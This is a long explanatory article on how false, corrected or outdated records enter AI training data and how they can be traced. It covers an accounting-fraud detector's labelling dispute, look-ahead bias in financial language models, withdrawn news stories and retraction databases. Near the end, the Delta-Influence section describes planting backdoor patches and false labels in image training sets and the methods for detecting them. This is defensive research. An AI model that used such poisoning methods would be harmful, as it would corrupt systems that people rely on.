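### The dispute over 17 cases

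Stephen Walker, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, found that the recoding had missed some cases. The team's program matched frauds in the test year to those in the training years by identifier, and recoded the matching training years as non-fraud. But 17 of the 413 cases had two identifiers. For example, Delphi was case 25041 in 2000 and 2001 and case 25042 in 2003 and 2004, so the program found no match and left the earlier years labelled as fraud.

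The identifier changed wherever a company was missing a year in the sample. Delphi's record for 2002 lacked a figure for long-term debt issuance, so the team dropped that year. Bin Ke told Walker by email that the team treated a fraud as serial only if its years were consecutive in the sample. Walker objected that the published paper did not mention this condition, and that a gap in the database does not interrupt a fraud. The 17 cases accounted for ten of the detector's 16 hits. When Walker restored the original identifiers and reran the program, it found nine.

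In *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"* (2021), Bao and colleagues found no evidence that the issue altered their paper's inferences. They argued that Walker should have retuned the number of trees after changing the training labels, and that he had ignored their results for other test periods. Walker reports in his *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (2021) that the detector found ten frauds with retuning. He replied that this was a gain of one case and that the team had called 2003 to 2008 its primary test period.

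Their best argument was that the SEC's case number could be the wrong basis for recoding, because a key event may expose a fraud long before the SEC's release. If a company admits in 2002 that its accounts were false, a researcher in 2003 has good reason to label them as fraud. But this argument supports recoding by the date of exposure, whereas the team had split the cases by gaps in the data. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, saw no reason why a missing accounting item would coincide with a fraud's exposure. He added that using early hints of fraud would change the task, because the original detector was supposed to predict confirmed SEC cases from accounts alone.

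In a 2022 erratum, Bao and colleagues wrote that they had intended to recode every spanning fraud, but that an error in their program had left about 10% unchanged, which helped the detector's performance. Walker disputed this in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article*, arguing that the program worked as written and that the fault lay in identifiers the team had added to the dataset without disclosing it. He asked the *Journal of Accounting Research*, which had published the paper, to investigate possible misconduct.

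The journal sent Walker its report in June 2023 but did not publish it, so the public account comes from a critic, Daniel Klein, who edits the journal that published Walker's critiques. In *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*, Klein (2023) writes that two reviewers judged misconduct had not been definitively established, and that the senior editors agreed and closed the case. He does not accuse the team of misconduct but objects that the report never examined how the error occurred.

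Gow took a similar view of the error. He reproduced the double identifiers in about 14 lines of code and doubted that anyone could have written such a step by accident. But he argued that the journal could retract the paper without deciding whether there was misconduct, because publishing guidelines allow a retraction when a major error makes the findings unreliable. He suggested that the journal do so and republish a corrected version.

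### What the labels did to the results

The two sides disagree about how the error arose, but their corrected numbers are close. NDCG@k in the table scores the top 1% of the ranking, with more credit for frauds ranked higher and a perfect score of 1.

| Version | Frauds found by the ensemble | Frauds found by logistic regression | NDCG@k, ensemble | NDCG@k, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
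| Original paper, 2020 | 16 | 9 | 0.049 | 0.028 |
| Walker's rerun, 2021 | 9 | not rerun | not given | not given |
| Erratum, 2022 | 10 | 8 | 0.0237 | 0.0273 |

Another measure, the AUC, barely changed, going from 0.725 to 0.7228, still 7.7% better than logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random fraud above a random honest company. It covers the whole ranking, but the wrongly labelled cases mainly affected the top. A regulator with time to investigate 60 companies cares about the top, and the original paper called NDCG@k the more useful measure for regulators.

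The corrected results don't show that logistic regression is better either. The detectors differ by two frauds out of roughly 360 flagged company-years, which could easily be chance. Both do several times better than picking companies at random, but the original claim of a 75% improvement in NDCG@k depended on a few labels that nobody should have had in the test years.

Recoding the spanning frauds also leaves another leak open. Suppose a fraud ran from 1999 to 2001 and the SEC announced it in 2006. Because the fraud ended before the test year, 2003, its years stay labeled as fraud in the training data, even though the SEC wouldn't announce it for another three years. Gow points out that an early draft of the Bao paper put the average delay between a fraud and its SEC release at five years, far longer than the two-year gap.

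A developer can prevent both leaks by storing, with each "fraud" label, the date the fraud became public. A detector trained as of date t should be trained on that label only if the fraud became public on or before t. The developer has to decide what counts as public (a company's admission, a restatement or an SEC release) and apply that rule to every case. With these dates, Bao and colleagues could have tested their argument about early exposure case by case.

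This makes detection harder, because the detector has fewer and older frauds to train on, but it also makes the test more realistic. Researchers get significantly different results from those of conventional tests when they evaluate misstatement detectors on data split by date, keep misstatements as rare as they really are, and allow for the delay in discovering fraud.

Recent company-years without a fraud finding are better treated as unknown than as honest, because some frauds may not have been discovered yet. If ten companies faked their accounts in 2001 and two have been caught by 2003, the training data contains eight frauds labelled as honest. Waiting longer to train a fraud detector would fix some of these labels, but the detector would then learn from older accounting tricks.

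Some frauds never get a label from the SEC. Gow found no release directed at Enron itself, perhaps because the company went bankrupt soon after its fraud came to light. Bao and colleagues ended their main test period in 2008 because regulators pursued fewer accounting frauds from about 2009. After 2008, a missing label is weaker evidence that a company was honest.

### Language models that remember the outcome

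Databases can store a date with each figure, but a language model's weights have no date field. The training data for a 2026 model may include Delphi's original accounts, the SEC's release and years of commentary. If a researcher gives the model the 2003 accounts and asks whether they look suspicious, its answer may come from that training data rather than from analysis of the accounts.

This makes it hard to test language models on accounts. *FinVerBench* (2026), which asks models to find errors planted in financial statements, warns that the models have probably read many SEC filings, so a model might spot a changed number because it remembers the real one. But having read about a fraud doesn't guarantee success. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) combines real filings, restated accounts and SEC releases, and asks models to find the true source of a company's results, spot misleading explanations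 and classify the misconduct. Models struggled, and larger or reasoning models did not do consistently better. The test covered open models of up to 32 billion parameters and a selection of GPT and DeepSeek models, so the newest systems may do better.

Investment backtests have the same weakness. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) says the returns of trading systems built on language models often collapse once the test passes the model's knowledge cutoff. Researchers could restrict tests to events after that date, but *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) points out that this period is usually too short for reliable statistics.

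*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* proposes FinCAD, which adjusts a language model's output without changing its weights. Before choosing each word, the model gives every candidate a score. FinCAD runs the model once on the material from the time and once with an instruction designed to bring out what it learned in training about later events. It then subtracts the second set of scores from the first, with a strength that depends on the company and the date. If "sell" scores highly mainly because the training data covered a later scandal, the subtraction should remove most of that effect. The method needs access to the model's scores, and it can only correct for knowledge that the instruction brings out.

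### Models trained only up to a date

A model trained only on text from before a given date has no knowledge of later events to remove. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The team sorted pages by the date a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it cannot contain news from 2016.

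Fine-tuning could have reintroduced information from later years. Developers often fine-tune small models on questions and answers written by larger, newer ones, whose training data may cover later events. To prevent this, Yan and colleagues had a current model write the questions and answers from each year's web pages, using only words from the source page and a fixed list of connecting words. A script rejected any pair that broke this rule.

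The team then measured how much a model gains from training on later data. They used models to classify 61,290 news headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the fair test, they classified each headline with a model whose training data ended in the year before the headline appeared. In the biased test, they used the 2024 model for every headline.

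A portfolio that bought companies with good headlines and bet against those with bad ones had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20 in the fair test and 3.65 in the biased test. Yan and colleagues also isolated the part of the 2024 model's judgments that differed from those of the earlier models. A difference of one standard deviation predicted an extra 0.26 percentage points of return the next day, which suggests that the 2024 model's judgments partly reflected training data about what happened to the shares.

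Some of the gain may come from the 2024 model being better at reading headlines, since it also scored slightly higher than the 2013 model on general language tests (an average of 41.8 against 39.4). Yan and colleagues think better training data is an unlikely explanation, partly because another family of date-limited models, PIT, performed steadily across its yearly versions after 2014. Hindsight also raised the Sharpe ratio of PIT's 4-billion-parameter base model from 3.37 to 3.52. A third family, ChronoGPT, showed no significant gain, but its predictions were weak to begin with.

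Building a date-limited model for every year takes a lot of computing, and the models are too small to replace the leading systems. Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. Yan and colleagues present them as tools for measuring look-ahead bias, and stress that nobody can add a date limit to a model that has already seen later text.

Models with a past cutoff are also wrong for someone who wants the truth about a company today. In the restated revenue example, a model with a 2022 cutoff would report $100 million. That is the right answer in a backtest set in 2022, but a lender asking in 2026 would need the restated figure of $70 million.

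## What happens when news reports are corrected or withdrawn?

When a company restates its revenue, both figures stay on file with their dates. News organisations usually correct a story at its existing web address instead. A developer who saved the page before the correction may therefore have a different text from one who saved it afterwards, under the same address, and either copy does not necessarily show that the other exists.

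### How newsrooms change a published story

An editor who learns of a mistake can correct the text and add a note explaining the error, or make a silent edit, which changes the text without a note. She can also withdraw the story by replacing it with an editor's note or taking the page down. A model trained on a page with a correction note can learn both the claim and its correction. After a silent edit, the page looks as if it had always been right. After a takedown, new crawls (automated collections of web pages) won't include the story, but older ones still contain it without a warning.

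News articles often change after publication. *NewsEdits* (2022) assembled 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles from 22 American, British and Canadian outlets, using services that monitor news sites for changes. The median article had two updates. Most updates were probably not corrections, since reporters keep adding quotes and new developments. If an article reports a death toll of 20 in the morning and 60 at night, both figures may have been correct when published.

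News agencies and newspapers license their stories to other sites, which is known as syndication. When the original publisher corrects a story, each licensed copy stays wrong until the site hosting it makes the correction too.

Scientific publishing has a shared list of withdrawn work, the Retraction Watch database, which the registration agency Crossref now distributes. Other services can check their records against it. When Gracia looked up a random sample of retracted papers in OpenAlex, an open index of research, the index held 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted. News has no widely used list of this kind. The services behind *NewsEdits* detect that a text has changed, but someone still has to work out whether the old text was false.

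### The Margaux Blanchard articles

In May 2025 the technology magazine *Wired* removed a feature about couples who married in online spaces such as the game Minecraft. The article, bylined Margaux Blanchard, quoted several people who do not appear to exist, Charlotte Tobitt reported in the trade publication *Press Gazette* (*Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'*).

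*Wired* became suspicious because the writer couldn't supply the details its payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the story through two AI-detection tools, and both rated it as probably written by a human, according to the magazine's account, quoted in MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*. A developer who relied on the same tools to filter training data would have let the article through.

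On 21 August, *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that *Business Insider* had also removed Blanchard's work and that the magazine *Index on Censorship* was taking down an article. TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles* reported that six publications had carried the byline. In September, *Business Insider* removed another 38 essays. The *Washington Post* linked the supposed author of one of them to someone using Blanchard's name, according to Slashdot's *Wired Retracts Article By 'AI Freelancer'*.

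Nobody has published a search for these articles in a training collection, but a crawl could still hold several kinds of copy:

- the *Wired* page as it stood before the removal
- copies in web archives, or on any partner site that republished the feature
- posts and newsletters that summarised it, perhaps without naming the author
- Blanchard's articles elsewhere, saved before each publisher acted
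- reports about the deception, from August 2025 onwards

Syndication adds copies that the original publisher doesn't control. For instance, Slashdot's link to the *Washington Post* investigation leads to a copy on MSN.

A model would learn that the articles were fake only from the reports about the deception, which focus on the byline and the publications. It could learn that Blanchard was invented and still repeat something one of her made-up interviewees supposedly said.

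The German reporter Claas Relotius resigned from *Der Spiegel* in 2018 after admitting to numerous fabrications. He had won the Deutscher Reporterpreis four times and CNN's "Journalist of the Year" award, so favouring prestigious journalism would not have kept his work out of training data. A developer who checked only his articles for *Der Spiegel* would also have missed his freelance work for other German-language publications.

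### Why the first version may outnumber the correction

Suppose a news agency reports that 12 people died in a factory fire, and 40 sites republish the story within an hour. The next morning the agency corrects the number to two on its own page, and five of the sites update their copies. If a language model is then trained on a crawl of all these pages, its training data will include 35 pages with the wrong number and six with the right one.

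Developers often remove near-duplicate pages before training, which would cut down the 35 copies. But the corrected story differs from the original by a single number, so the filter might discard it as another duplicate. Unless the filter uses dates to choose between them, it could keep either version.

Nobody appears to have measured this for news. The closest figures come from Gracia, who searched public web collections used for training for errors that official bodies had already corrected. At least 124 of 1,764 errors in EU legislation remained uncorrected, 113 of them on websites outside the EU's control. In a sample of another collection, 60 errors in internet standards appeared on pages crawled more than a month after someone had reported the mistake, and the corrected wording appeared on a later page for only two of them. Gracia did not find most of the errors he searched for, although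 he could only establish minimum counts.

News may be different because reporters return to a major disaster for weeks, so the final death toll appears in follow-up articles and encyclopaedias. A crawler that first visits a page months after publication will also collect the corrected text. The first version is most likely to dominate the training data when a story gets only a day of attention and other outlets ignore the correction. Researchers could test this by searching a public training collection for both the early and late versions from *NewsEdits*, using the tracing methods in the next section.

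### Assistants and outdated news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, examined how AI assistants handle news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%, most often with the sources, and significant inaccuracies in 20%.

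Outdated information was one of the most common inaccuracies. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants named him as the current pope in some answers. Copilot did so while giving the date of his death. When asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

The assistants had particular trouble with developing stories. About two months after the Myanmar earthquake, journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about how many people had died, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combine articles published at different times, so someone asking about the earthquake could get an early death toll alongside details from a much later report.

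But an outdated article differs from a corrected one. The BBC had no reason to correct its 2006 report, and an assistant could have avoided the mistake by checking the date. Checking the date doesn't help with a withdrawn article, because the story was false when it was published. The EBU's companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), has categories for outdated facts, outdated sources and wrongly attributed syndicated copies, but none for answers based on corrected or withdrawn stories. The study therefore can't show how often such answers occurred.

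Newer versions of the assistants in the study have since come out. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant inaccuracies had already fallen from 31% to 25% between December 2024 and mid-2025. Outdated answers have persisted, though. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it reports that no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind its more sensitive questions, but some presented old policies or figures as current.

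### False stories and false premises

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search over two weeks in February 2026. The chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about BBC reports from the same day. The four best systems answered more than 90% correctly. In 71.5% of the errors, the chatbot had either failed to find a relevant page or found one with different details.

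The test treated each BBC article as correct on the day it was published, so any mistake the BBC later corrected would remain in the answer key.

The study also found that chatbots often get BBC news second-hand. The BBC restricts automated collection of its pages, and three of the six systems cited the BBC in at most 0.2% of their answers. A system that reads another outlet's account of a BBC story will miss a correction on the BBC's page unless the other outlet repeats it.

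People who have read a withdrawn story may ask about it as though it were true. Suzgun and colleagues tested something similar by changing one detail in questions about real events. For example, they took a description of the nine people killed in an avalanche and asked about it as though it described the six survivors. Four leading systems' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 64% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 20%.

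The researchers had invented these falsehoods, so a web search was unlikely to find pages supporting them. A search about a withdrawn story might find old copies that support it, reports of its withdrawal, or both. The results show that chatbots often accept a user's mistaken premise, but the error rate for withdrawn news could be higher or lower.

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR questioned six chatbots with web access about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. NPR chose the stories with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked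 why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

This result is much better than the one in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), where ten AI tools repeated false news claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard's test used different tools, questions and scoring, so the two results don't establish a trend. NewsGuard attributed the increase it found partly to web search, because chatbots that could search no longer declined to answer.

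The stories in NPR's test were also easier to check than many withdrawn articles would be, because NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of each one. An obscure feature that an editor quietly takes down may never get one. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones.

In one of the test's failures, Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never published it and so had nothing to correct. A developer who checked training data only against publishers' corrections would miss fakes of this kind.

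### The nearest test of a correction

No published experiment seems to have studied corrected news stories separately. To do that, researchers would need pairs of original and corrected articles, with the date of each change, and would have to ask models about the disputed facts with and without web search. They would also need to ask similar questions about uncorrected articles, to separate the effect of a correction from ordinary forgetting.

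Gracia ran the closest experiment, using EU legislation rather than news. He asked five language models 59 questions whose answers differed between the original and corrected texts, without giving them any documents. In 57% of the answers, the models gave neither version. When they gave one, it was the wrong one 45% of the time.

He then showed the models both passages and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected passage in 53% of cases, barely better than guessing, and naming the law made no difference. When he gave each passage's date and marked which was the original and which was the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The smallest, Mistral 7B, did so 65% of the time.

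The labelled version was an easy test because the labels made the answer almost obvious. It also tested only labels in the model's input, and labels in the training data might have less effect. News corrections differ from legal ones because other reports may help a model judge which version of an event is plausible.

But the unlabelled passages closely resemble the two versions of a news story that an editor has changed without notice. If neither version carries a date or a note, a model that encounters both has little basis for favouring the later one. Developers can recover some of the missing information by recording when they collected each page and comparing it with later versions, but only the newsroom can explain why the text changed.

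## How can the affected training data be found?

A developer who learns that a record is false has to find every place where the training data repeats it. The search can start from a notice issued by a journal or company, if there is one. Otherwise, it has to start from a wrong answer by the model or from signs of fraud in the records.

### Matching notices to the training data

The developer can look up retracted papers in the Retraction Watch database. Its staff search publishers' sites and social media by hand every day for words such as "withdrawn", according to *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions*. Crossref, which registers DOIs (permanent identifiers for academic papers), bought the database in 2023 and made it free to download.

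Crossref expected its purchase of the Retraction Watch database to fill critical gaps in what publishers report to it. EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023) gives 14,000 retractions in Crossref's own records, 43,000 in Retraction Watch's, and about 50,000 in the two combined. So publishers had not reported roughly 36,000 of the retractions in Retraction Watch's database, and Retraction Watch had missed about 7,000 that publishers did report.

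The list grew from more than 56,000 retracted publications in September 2024 to more than 63,000 by February 2026, according to the Hamburg university library page TUHH (2026). That is about 400 more a month, so a developer needs to repeat the match regularly.

Some entries in the database don't justify removing anything from the training data. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) explains that the database classifies each notice as a retraction, an expression of concern, a correction or a reinstatement, and assigns reasons from a list of 111. In August 2024, about 4,800 of its 55,237 entries were not retractions, according to *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, and some of the retractions were a publisher's mistake or came with a corrected replacement. Corrections and expressions of concern are added only when staff or readers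 happen to notice them, according to *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest*, so a paper's absence from the database is weak evidence that its journal hasn't corrected it.

The developer then looks for each retracted paper in the training data, preferably by DOI. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) matched papers by DOI and, when that failed, by fuzzy title matching, which allows small differences in wording. Gracia used only titles and years to count the retracted papers in one training collection. He left out titles that were short or not unique, and an AI model classified 145 of 150 sampled matches as correct. That check measured false matches, but it couldn't detect retracted papers that the search missed because the collection stored them under a different title.

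Searching the training data for the word "retracted" isn't enough, because some retracted papers aren't labelled. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports that more than 20% of retracted full texts on publishers' websites and about 20% of those on open-access platforms carried no label.

Company accounts have identifiers too, but these can fail, as when Delphi appeared under two numbers in the fraud detector's training data. News has no list to match against, so a developer has to compare saved versions of each page.

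### Copies, excerpts and translations

The match may find only one copy of a paper, even if the training data also contains a preprint, a copy from the author's website, or a blog post that quotes the abstract. Developers can find exact copies by searching for distinctive sentences, and lightly edited ones by counting how many short runs of words two documents share.

A translation of a fraudulent paper shares almost no wording with the original. To find one, a developer can use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. But searching this way for "green coffee extract reduces obesity" would also return articles that dispute the claim, so a person or another model has to read the results before the developer deletes anything.

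Short corrections are a problem even for exact searches. When Gracia searched a collection of EU laws for corrected errors, his program could distinguish the wrong wording from the right wording in only 70% of cases.

Links can help locate some of the affected excerpts. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found affected articles through a Crossref service that logs links from Wikipedia to academic papers. The service covers only papers with a valid DOI, and it can't find an article that repeats a finding without linking to the source.

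### Documents that relied on the source

A review can pass on a false result without copying a sentence of the original paper. Xu and colleagues traced 1,330 retracted clinical trials into later research. The trials had been cited 82,398 times, about 62 times each, but only 847 systematic reviews had used their data in a meta-analysis. That is about one review for every hundred citations, so deleting everything that cites a retracted trial would remove a lot of unaffected text.

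Xu and colleagues searched for meta-analyses that included any of 1,330 retracted trials, and found none for three quarters of the trials. They report that a retracted trial contaminates an average of 13 meta-analyses in three reviews, but that average covers only the 312 trials that entered any review. The average over all 1,330 is about three meta-analyses. Citations of retracted papers in general are also uneven. In Gracia's sample of 397, one paper received 637 of the 2,210 citations made a year or more after retraction.

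The reviews rarely include a warning about retracted trials. Most were published before any of their trials had been retracted, but 38% were published afterwards. Only 5% of reviews are corrected after a retraction, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

It is less clear how much the retracted studies affect the reviews' results. Possamai and colleagues examined 50 reviews from 25 leading medical journals, 74% of them published before the retraction, according to their research centre, CRESS. Removing the retracted studies changed the statistical significance of 18 of 173 meta-analyses, or about 10%, according to GPnotebook, compared with 16% for Xu and colleagues. *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, by Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, cites an earlier study of 50 meta-analyses that found little influence.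 The choice of reviews probably explains part of the difference, since small meta-analyses are easier to overturn. In Xu and colleagues' data, the odds that the effect would change direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses of ten studies as for those of twenty or more.

A guideline on preventing nausea after surgery shows why someone has to read the derived documents. It cites a review whose comparison of droperidol with granisetron depended on retracted trials. The guideline doesn't use that comparison, but it does cite the review to support a statement that the safety of anti-nausea drugs is well established. The review's comparison of dizziness between droperidol and a placebo pooled eight trials, all of which journals have since retracted. A developer who checked only the first comparison would have concluded that the guideline was unaffected.

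This work is slow. Xu and colleagues trained 60 student volunteers to extract the data from the meta-analyses. The team has published its core datasets, so developers of medical models can start from its list of reviews.

Developers also need citation links, which the training data may no longer contain. Gracia tried to trace citations inside the same collection of papers, but only three of the 3,001 he checked still had a reference list, so he had to get the links from OpenAlex.

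### Text written by earlier models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. If the earlier model learned a fraudulent claim, its output may repeat the claim with no title, DOI or citation to search for.

A lineage record can solve part of this problem. It links each item in the training data to the items and programs that produced it. For a synthetic document, it would list the model, the instruction and any source text the model was given. If DatedGPT stored the address of the source web page with each generated question and answer, someone could find the questions based on a withdrawn page by searching for its address.

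When a model writes from memory, the developer has no source page to store and can only search the output for the claim itself or discard everything the affected model wrote on the subject. A lineage record also begins when the developer acquires the data, so it can't show that a downloaded web page was based on a fraudulent paper.

Some papers that appear to be written by people contain machine-written text. Lin (2026) interviewed Maxim Topaz of Columbia University for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"). Topaz's team checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that don't exist. The rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers, so a search based on correction and retraction notices would miss nearly all of them.

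An invented reference suggests that a model wrote part of a paper and that nobody checked the text properly, but it doesn't prove that the paper's data are invented. Topaz became interested in the problem after a chatbot put an invented reference in his own commentary, and it got past his checks until a journal editor questioned it. His system was 91% accurate. He wants journals to run such checks before peer review, and developers could run them before training.

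### From a wrong answer to its source

Users may notice a model's false answer before anyone connects it to a bad source. If the training data is public, the developer can search it for the words of the answer. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models by finding long word-for-word matches between an answer and the training text. It misses paraphrases, and a match doesn't prove that the model got its answer from that document, because many other documents may make the same claim in different words.

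Data attribution tries to estimate the cause directly. Its best-known tool, the influence function, approximates what would happen to an answer if the developer removed one record and retrained the model. For a training record z and an answer q, the score is

S(z, q) = ∇L(q; w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; w)

The weights w, the loss L and its slope ∇L are the same as in the training formula. ∇L(z; w) is the slope for the training record, and ∇L(q; w) is the slope for the answer, with that answer treated as the correct label. H, the Hessian, is a table with an entry for every pair of weights, showing how the slope for one weight changes when the other changes. H⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number.

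A high score means that training on z pushed the model towards q. With n records in the training data, removing z would raise the loss on q by about S/n, which makes the answer less likely. In a model with a single weight, slopes of 2 and 3 and a curvature of 6 give a score of 2 × 3 / 6 = 1. If there are 1,000 records, removing this one raises the loss by about 0.001. (Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, print the formula with a minus sign. The sign is reversed here so that support for an answer counts as positive, which fits the way they describe their results.)

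The exact calculation is impossible for large models because the Hessian is too big. For a language model with eight billion weights, it would be a table of 64 billion billion entries. Practical methods such as EK-FAC replace it with much smaller tables for each layer of the network. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The developer still has to compute a slope for every suspect training record, and checking a whole training collection means doing this for billions of documents.

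The scores are also unreliable. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that removing the record changes the weights only slightly. Developers usually stop training a large network before it reaches a minimum, and removing thousands of copies of a claim is not a slight change. Also, once a model has learned a repeated claim thoroughly, the loss on each copy is nearly flat, so every copy gets a low score even though the copies together caused the answer.

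### Delta-Influence

Li and colleagues designed Delta-Influence to get better results from the same scores. It starts from one wrong answer, such as a photograph that an image classifier has mislabelled, and works as follows:

1. Make several altered copies of the photograph by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and pair each copy with a random label.
2. Calculate every training image's influence score for the original wrong answer and for each altered copy.
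3. Flag the training images whose scores fall sharply for nearly all the copies.
4. Retrain the model without the flagged images, or use an unlearning method.

The method identifies corrupt training images by how their scores change. A corrupt image supports the wrong answer because it links a particular pattern to a false label. Changing the label and blurring the pattern breaks that link, so its score drops sharply. The scores of sound images mostly change less, and in no consistent direction.

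To test this, the team corrupted up to 1% of the images in two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in three ways. They added a small patch and a false label, added a faint pattern across the whole image and a false label, or added a faint pattern but kept the correct label. The table compares Delta-Influence with plain EK-FAC scores on CIFAR-10, where 500 of the 50,000 images were corrupt.

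| Corruption | Corrupt images found, EK-FAC | Corrupt images found, Delta-Influence | Flags that were right, EK-FAC | Flags that were right, Delta-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false label | 67.1% | 99.1% | 2.8% | 17.6% |
| Faint pattern, false label | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| Faint pattern, correct label | 17.4% | 19.4% | 0.8% | 3.3% |

Delta-Influence did better in nearly every column, but most of its flags were still wrong. In the patch test it flagged about 2,800 images, of which 496 were corrupt. The classifier had so many sound images that it could do without the other 2,300. Retraining without the flagged images cut the attack's success rate below 5% in all six tests, compared with three for EK-FAC. A developer with only a few hundred proven accounting frauds to train on would have too few to discard five good records for every bad one.

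In the last row, the method found only 19.4% of the corrupt images, but these were the ones that did the damage. Removing them stopped the attack completely, whereas removing the other 80.6% had no effect.

A developer who has a retraction notice can use the retracted paper to write questions, see which ones the model gets wrong, and trace those answers back to the training data. This seems better than starting from the known bad record and looking for others like it. Li and colleagues tried starting from a corrupt training image. It worked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it found only 8.4% of the corrupt images and the attack still succeeded every time. Tracing several wrong answers helps more than tracing one. On a collection of larger photographs, using five instead of one raised the share of correct flags from 49% to 67% in the patch test.

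All these tests used image classifiers and planted patterns. Fraudulent papers don't share a hidden pattern, and a language model's answer has no simple label to swap. A version for text could pair a reworded question with a changed answer, but its error rates could be quite different from those for image classifiers.

### Fraud that nobody has flagged

Retraction notices cover only part of the fraud in the scientific record. *Beyond retractions*, a response to Xu and colleagues, calls retractions the tip of a much larger iceberg. Developers could look for the rest with a detector such as Pub-Guard-LLM (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 10,000 biomedical articles.

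The detector takes an article's title, abstract, authors, affiliations and journal, along with ratings of the journal's rank and of how often other researchers cite the authors and their institutions. It gives a verdict and an explanation. It can work from this information alone, look up related articles first, or have one model argue for the article and another against it before a third gives the verdict.

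Chen and colleagues report how many of the retracted articles each mode found (its recall, R) and its F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right. The precision P follows from the other two:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

In the main test set, 22.4% of the articles had been retracted. The last two columns below apply the same error rates to 100,000 papers, 2% of which are fraudulent. That share is close to an estimate Chen and colleagues cite for papers that resemble paper-mill products.

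| Mode | Recall | Precision in the test | Frauds found, of 2,000 | Sound papers flagged, of 98,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article alone | 84.8% | 61% | 1,700 | 15,600 |
| With related articles | 66.9% | 73% | 1,340 | 7,000 |
| Debate | 90.7% | 57% | 1,810 | 19,300 |

In the debate mode, more than nine in ten of the flagged papers would be sound. Even the most careful mode would wrongly flag about five papers for each fraudulent one it caught. Chen and colleagues also cite a far higher estimate of fraud, in which over a fifth of new medical articles are at least partly fraudulent. If that estimate is right, a developer of medical models would see precision closer to that in the test.

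These numbers are imprecise because the team counted every retracted article as fraudulent and every other article as legitimate. Many retractions have causes other than fraud, and some of the apparent false alarms may be frauds that nobody has caught yet.

The ratings also bias the detector, which performed worse on articles by prestigious authors and institutions. A developer who deleted everything it flagged might remove sound work by little-known researchers while keeping fraudulent work by famous ones. The detector is more useful for deciding which papers a person should check first.

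General-purpose models are not an easy replacement. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Mistral Large often classified every article as legitimate, whereas the models in Thelwall's tests found errors in most articles.

### What developers record and disclose

A developer can run these searches only if it has kept the training data and knows where each item came from. Few large companies publish this information, and outsiders can't check the results without it.

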